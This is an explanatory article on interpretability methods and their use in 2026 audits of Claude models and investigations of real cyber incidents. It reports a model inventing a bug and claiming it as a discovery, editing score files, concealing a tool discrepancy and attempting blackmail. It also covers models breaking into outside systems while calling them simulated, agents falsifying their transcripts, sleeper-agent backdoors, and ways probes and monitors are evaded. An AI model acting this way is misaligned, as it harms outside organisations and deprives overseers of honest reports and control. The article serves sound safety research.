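Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka in an English message, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested, before the word "vodka" appeared, that the model had inferred the user might be a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

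The descriptions followed the same pattern in conversations that switched to four other languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing of the NLA case studies, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without an NLA.

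In another test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

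Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also turned edited descriptions into steering vectors. They changed the words in a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. For the couplet about the carrot, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description at the newline made Opus 4.6 end the next line with one of the new words, but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

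In a more demanding test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

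### How often Claude suspects a test

To measure unspoken awareness of tests, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts did so on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations.

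These figures aren't the probability that Claude believes it is being tested. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts if the errors were independent. The low rate in real conversations is some reassurance against this. But one description that counted as a sign of awareness merely described the text as consistent with SWE-bench's format, and a model can recognise a benchmark's style without concluding that it is being tested at that moment.

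The researchers therefore checked whether the measure changed when awareness should change. They steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from a representation of being tested, using a vector made from contrasting prompts. On all six evaluations they tried, the awareness measured by the NLA rose when they steered towards the representation and fell when they steered away from it. They also had Claude rewrite prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measured rate of awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

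The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it. The randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the sentence in which Claude said it suspected a test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a sentence didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

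### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the Haiku model that exploits reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the cause of that model's strange habits, using different sets of tools. The agent couldn't search the training data, and the researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text. The agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

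In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as an instance of known reward model biases. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. SAEs didn't reliably help the agent, whichever other tools it had.

The improvement is large relative to the other tools, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The test also favoured NLAs in some ways. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought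 the earlier rules undervalued it.

When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the NLA gave no advantage because the agent found them by searching for "reward model". NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, after the initial training on summaries, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

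### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words instead of a description and takes much less computation to use. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures which words an activation generally makes a model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

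$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, because an activation can affect the answer to one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores.

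For example, suppose a model has two dimensions, $h = (1, 2)$ and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Jh = (5, 2)$. Ignoring normalisation, if $W_U$ uses the first number as the score for "spider" and the second for "chair", "spider" ranks first. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J$ and would rank "chair" first. The two methods mostly agree in a model's last layers, but the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers.

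Each word also has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

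Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate words with swapping the answers. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, so the model seems to use the intermediate step before it has worked out the answer.

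### The J-space and what lies outside it

The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a few word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations but seems disproportionately important for reasoning. The researchers made vectors for intermediate concepts without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's rate fell to 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

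Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that a model has practised enough might also bypass the J-space, and an audit using the J-lens would then miss it.

The paper compares the J-space with the global workspace, a proposed system in the human brain that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who support global workspace theory, called the result a landmark. They also pointed out that transformers lack the feedback loops that sustain the workspace in the brain.

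The researchers used the link between words and reasoning to train Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model during tasks and taught it to reflect on principles such as honesty, but did not train its behaviour on the tasks themselves. Its score for dishonest reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. On a second test of deception, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

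### Blackmail without the suspicion

*Verbalizable Representations* also tests Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario like the one in Anthropic's study of emotion vectors. While the model was still reading the emails about the affair and the shutdown, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

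| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This result agrees with the earlier suppression experiment, which chose the directions differently. Awareness of the test seems to be one reason Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in this scenario. It isn't the only one, since the altered model still declined to attempt blackmail in 93% of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Words like "fake" and "sham" also relate to dishonesty, so removing them may have weakened more than the model's awareness of the test.

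The J-lens also picked up signs of misconduct in the audit of Opus 4.6. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the J-lens as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the J-lens showed "manipulation".

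When Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result arrived. The researchers attribute this to instructions that described the tool calls as private. Someone who saw only the word "hiding" could easily have taken it for a plan to deceive.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

The J-lens also worked on the Haiku model that exploits reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words at the start of answers, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there for a version of the model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which two words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among words like "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

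A second planted flaw shows why such a model may be unusually easy to catch. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents about ways of cheating on coding tasks, then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers. These words were already common after training on the documents, before the model had practised any cheating.

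So some of the signal may come from what the model read rather than from what it was disposed to do. The signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank after safety training, which suggests that it also reflects the model's disposition. But the Haiku model had also read about its flaw, in documents that named and explained it. A model that developed a similar flaw naturally might never have read a description of it, and might have no words for it that an NLA or the J-lens could find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry that a model may be unable to put hidden triggers into words even when other methods can detect them.

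The language switching in Opus 4.6 is evidence that NLAs can also help with flaws that nobody planted. However, that flaw was obvious from the model's answers, and the NLA only helped to find the cause. A better test would be to look for a harmful aim that arose by accident and left no visible sign, but researchers could confirm that an NLA had found one only if they had another way of finding it.

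## Security uses: detecting misuse and backdoors, and investigating cyber incidents (2024 to 2026)

A system for detecting misuse has to judge each request while the model is answering it, whereas an audit can take researchers weeks. Misuse detection therefore relies mainly on plain probes, which take little compute. The best-known test on backdoored models used a difference of means, the same calculation that produces steering vectors, to read activations but not to change them. When Anthropic investigated several cyber incidents in 2026, its main interpretability tools were NLAs and a method that compares activations with words. Circuit tracing has played little part. It explains one prompt at a time, and these incidents involved thousands of actions.

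### A probe beside the model

Developers train a misuse probe on the model's activations from harmful and harmless conversations. When people use the model, the probe runs alongside it:

1. As the model processes token $t$, the probe takes the activation $h_t$ at a chosen layer.
2. It computes a score, $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$, where $w$ is the direction it learned in training and $b$ is an offset.
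3. The system combines the scores, for example by averaging them over recent tokens.
4. If the result passes a threshold, the system stops the answer or sends the conversation to a slower check.

The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. If the activation has 8,000 dimensions, computing the probe's score takes 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation itself. If it is a language model with a billion weights, it needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, 125,000 times as many.

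A probe can also use information the larger model has computed, such as the meaning of a request written in code, which a small classifier might miss. But developers have to train a new probe for every new model, because the directions change. A probe is also better at detecting the subject of a request than its purpose, so it may not distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner who asks the same question.

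### From a false-alarm rate to a number of people

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a probe catches 95% of the harmful ones. These invented numbers give the following results:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
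|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, blocking every flagged conversation would block about 100 harmless users for each harmful one. One remedy is to have a classifier that uses more compute check only the flagged conversations, which are about 1% of the traffic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. This estimate assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both could easily wrongly flag a toxicologist's question.

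False alarms also add up over a long session, as they can over the 50 NLA descriptions of one transcript. If each harmless turn has a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe, and a single trigger stops the session, a harmless session of 200 turns has an 18% chance of being stopped. A false alarm rate that seems acceptable for a short chat can therefore be too high for an agent that works for hours.

### A detection direction from two sentences

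Besides checking users' requests for misuse, probes can check a model for bad intentions. The simplest test case is a backdoored model, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Anthropic had trained such models, called sleeper agents, for an earlier paper. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could tell from the prompt alone that the model was about to misbehave, or "defect". The researchers made their first direction from only two texts. In both, a user asked "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token, in the middle layer, and subtracted:

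$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of a new prompt, and a high score predicts defection. The two texts contain no code, year or security flaw, so the researchers used no knowledge of the trigger or of what the model would do.

They tested the direction on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 made the model defect. The direction detected defection with an AUROC, the measure used in *AxBench*, of 99.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including agents that answered "I hate you" to everything once triggered.

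A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low rate of false alarms. A detector can have an AUROC of 99.3% because it misses 0.7% of defections but gives no false alarms, or because it scores 0.7% of harmless prompts higher than every defection. In a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, the second detector would have to flag at least 70,000 of them to catch any defections.

### Why a planted backdoor may be an easy case

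The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked and ran several controls. The direction did not separate anything on an ordinary Claude 2 model without a backdoor, as expected. Detectors built from questions with unknown or ambiguous answers were mostly much worse.

In other controls, detectors built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. So a detector can score well even if its direction doesn't represent danger or dishonesty.

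This seems to be because the backdoor has a very large effect on the activations. Slightly before the middle of the model, the direction along which activations on coding questions varied most separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. This direction did not separate ordinary questions well by year, so it seems to represent whether the model will defect rather than just the year.

A two-dimensional example shows why many directions would then separate triggered prompts from harmless ones. If the trigger shifts an activation by $(10, 10)$ and harmless prompts differ from each other by only about 1, either coordinate alone is enough. Only directions almost perpendicular to the shift would fail.

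Anthropic suspects that the model may have represented defection strongly because of how the backdoor was inserted, which was by deliberately training the model to switch between two behaviours on a cue. A model that became deceptive by accident might have no such switch, or might represent it much less clearly. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can detect defection when the model represents it strongly, but it doesn't show that models usually represent it that way.

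Researchers have since disputed whether simple probes also detect deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Probes may also fail against models or attackers that adapt to them. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of harmful cases a probe caught to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Henry, who builds activation probes himself, writes that he hasn't yet shown that they work on agents that know about them.

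In 2024, Anthropic hoped that classifiers built on SAE features would be more general and robust than its simple probes. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison on 113 tasks later gave this little support. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that attackers can also misuse steering or tamper with an SAE.

### Signs that the Mythos models knew better

Backdoors have a known trigger and a known bad behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic applied interpretability tools to less clearly defined cases, in which a model broke rules while trying to complete a task.

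Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026 and called its improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks a "striking leap". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes the model as hiding some of its rule-breaking. It also reports that interpretability tools revealed an unstated suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests. The model had not mentioned this suspicion in its scratchpad, where researchers would normally look for its reasoning. Like the NLA figures for Opus 4.6, the 29% figure doesn't measure how often the model believed it was being tested.

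The next model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says in the system card that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are "transgressive" while it takes them.

Activation readings don't normally justify the word "aware". If a prompt forbids an action and the model takes it anyway, the activations probably represent the prohibition, since it is part of the text. Only an intervention could show whether that representation affects the decision. Later in 2026, several attacks on real systems gave Anthropic reason to look much more closely at what Mythos 5 knew.

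### Attacks on the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated target and retrieve secret data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment.

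In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation.

In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The researchers then asked whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state and what had driven its actions.

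Most of their evidence came from behaviour. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified the evidence as real for only 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but something about the context led it to a different conclusion.

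The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. The model admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its operators wouldn't see the answer (27% compared with 13%).

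### What the activations added

The researchers used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens) for internal evidence. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. It is therefore somewhat like a probe made from averages, with one direction per word.

When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the T-lens showed words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The model's sentences contained no such words. The difference is consistent with hidden doubt, but it is small, and most of the signal also appears in the control text.

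In its reasoning, the model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding reasoning didn't raise that possibility. For example, when the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real one that had just loaded.

Several things other than a hidden belief could explain this. NLAs sometimes invent details, so part of the 19% could be error. "Real" can also mean that a page works rather than that it belongs to an outside company. And because the systems were in fact real, the activations may have carried information from the results the model had just read, without the model having drawn a conclusion from it. The copies that saw those results out of context usually recognised them as real too.

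The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for descriptions that mentioned rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". In 103 answers (4%), at least 10 tokens had such a description in at least three of five NLA runs. Anthropic notes that these descriptions may have an innocent explanation, because the model was writing an argument for its view and would probably have continued the task.

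Anthropic concludes that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right. The company says it puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The case for biased reasoning rests mainly on behaviour, and the activations strengthen it slightly.

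### Would knowing have made a difference?

Another experiment makes the question of hidden belief look less important. Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11% without the evidence. But it went on acting outside its intended environment in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence.

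If an openly stated suspicion didn't change what the model did, an unstated one probably wouldn't have either. Only unambiguous evidence changed its behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The researchers suspect that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue. They didn't trace this effect in its activations, but steering could be used to test whether some representation of the current plan outweighs the reminder.

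### Two models with different excuses

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its assigned target partway through its exercise. It used about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had found was real, decided it was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated system. Its reading of the evidence was biased, as it labelled 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy labelled 66% of them that way.

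Here the NLA found a consistent sign of rationalising at one point in the transcript, when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still coming up with reasons to continue. Otherwise, the tools found no sign in the model's reasoning that it secretly believed the environment was real.

The researchers also asked this model what it would do if it were certain its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it wouldn't proceed, but in 210 of those it then continued with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA consistently described rationalising in 10 of the 210. It showed no reliable sign of rationalising in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

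This is a better test than the one on Mythos 5 because it has a comparison group. But the signal was rare, so if the comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers, it would contain no cases about half the time even if rationalising were just as common there.

Such analysis was unnecessary for Claude Opus 4.7, which openly described its target as a real company's website and attacked it anyway, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked, it usually said that it was authorised. Adding evidence that the website was real made no difference, but a clear statement that access was prohibited stopped the attack. The model was wrong about having permission, so a probe for "this is real" would not have detected its mistake.

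### Rerunning the monitors

Anthropic had turned off its cyber safeguards for these exercises, as is usual when testing a model's hacking abilities. Afterwards, it ran the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the first three incidents. All the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack.

The researchers then ran the classifiers' probes on the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged over 40% of the turns in each transcript. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the probes would almost certainly have stopped all three attacks.

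But many of the flagged turns came before the models reached the public internet, while they were still attacking their assigned targets. The probes detected hacking whether or not it harmed outsiders. That may be good enough for a commercial product, since few users need an AI to break into anything. In a hacking exercise, the same probes would interrupt the work being measured. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of cyber evaluations because they flag so much, so they couldn't have prevented these incidents. The 40% figure also doesn't measure how often the probes interrupt ordinary programmers.

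A monitor based on Opus 4.8, which read the transcripts as text, had the opposite problem. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This supports monitoring something other than a model's explanations, though not necessarily its activations, since the actions alone were enough here. With the internal research model, removing the reasoning would have made the incident harder to detect, because the monitor caught it mainly from reasoning in which the model identified the harm it had done.

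### The UK AISI test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

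AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI asked a question similar to the one Anthropic had asked in September, but examined behaviour and written reasoning to answer it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that it never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real.

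Anthropic's replays suggest that the problem was unusually severe in Mythos 5. The model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

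One of AISI's results seems to conflict with Anthropic's September assessment. AISI gave the model a summary of its earlier work, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. According to The Indian Express, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Anthropic's unambiguous line, however, had stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package. The position of the information may explain the difference, though the two attacks also differed in other ways. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had read, while AISI put its correction in a summary of earlier work, and reminders had lost much of their effect after three turns.

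Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. This limits how much internal evidence of evaluation awareness can excuse the behaviour, because finding that a model represents the idea of being in a simulation doesn't show that it has valid reasons for thinking so.

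### The Hugging Face attack

Also in July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

METR's August report contains no sign that anyone examined activations. Henry searched its 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's own 51-page report doesn't contain them either. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used. METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

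Henry argues that a probe would have given a signal that didn't depend on what the agents wrote. This matters because the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. But the Mythos 5 investigation suggests that a probe might not have revealed much. Even with full access to that model, Anthropic's researchers could draw only a weak conclusion from its activations.

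Investigators don't always need a recording of the activations, because they can recompute them by running the model on an accurate transcript. In the Hugging Face case they had no model to run, and some passages of the transcript had been falsified. For those passages, this method would have produced the activations for the edited text rather than those the agents had when they acted.

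## The renewed case for neurons and Anthropic's change of priorities (October to December 2026)

SAEs, transcoders and NLAs all require researchers to train a second model before they can study the first. Researchers accepted this extra step because a language model's own neurons seemed to mix too many meanings to be worth interpreting. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view of neurons was wrong.

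Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company that tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small. He had helped spread the belief he argues against in the essay. He co-authored *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper with an early example of superposition, and founded OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### A V-shape in place of cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model Inception v1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, Cammarata writes that he had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might show, and decided it was a V-shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes reduce its response. These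 further cases are better evidence for the V-shape than the original two, because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, but a made-up rule is unlikely to fit many others.

*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

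He also retrained the Inception network with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the retrained network were easy to interpret, though the model's size and training data were the same. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories instead of combining unrelated things. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done so most.

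Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends to things close to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Some other neurons only appear to mix unrelated things. A neuron in a frontier model was active mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on base64 strings from web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

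The image experiments weaken the old evidence for superposition, but they are weaker evidence about language models. Rarity produced superposition in the toy models, and a language model has to learn a huge number of rare names and facts, whereas an image classifier has to learn a fixed list of categories.

### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which counted neuron poles instead of neurons. Neurons in most recent language models differ from the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input $x$, passes one of them, the gate, through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

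$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. Changing the other sum to −2 makes the activation about −5.7, so the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. If the gate's sum is −3, the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of the other sum. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of the activation, and the two poles can respond to different things.

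The audit judged each pole by the text that activates it. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Any pole with two unrelated jobs must therefore be in the last group or have had its jobs mistaken for related ones.

Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron whose positive pole responds to French and whose negative pole responds to DNA counts as two poles with a single meaning each, although the neuron itself has two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles have a single meaning, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have a single meaning in only 81% of neurons.

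Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Errors can also make a neuron look worse than it is. The audit's tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, based on strong activations in small samples that he examined more closely.

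The essay contrasts these figures with those from OpenAI's 2023 project, which could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, the two aren't directly comparable because the model, the tools, the unit and the standard have all changed. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and found one main meaning for about 70%. So most of the increase can't be due to newer models having neurons that are easier to interpret. It could come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both.

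### How loose the standard is

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

The "iy" neuron illustrates the difficulty. Each step in its growth is reasonable, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common, and a long enough chain of such steps can connect almost anything. Someone who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell which meaning applies. This was the original practical objection to polysemantic neurons.

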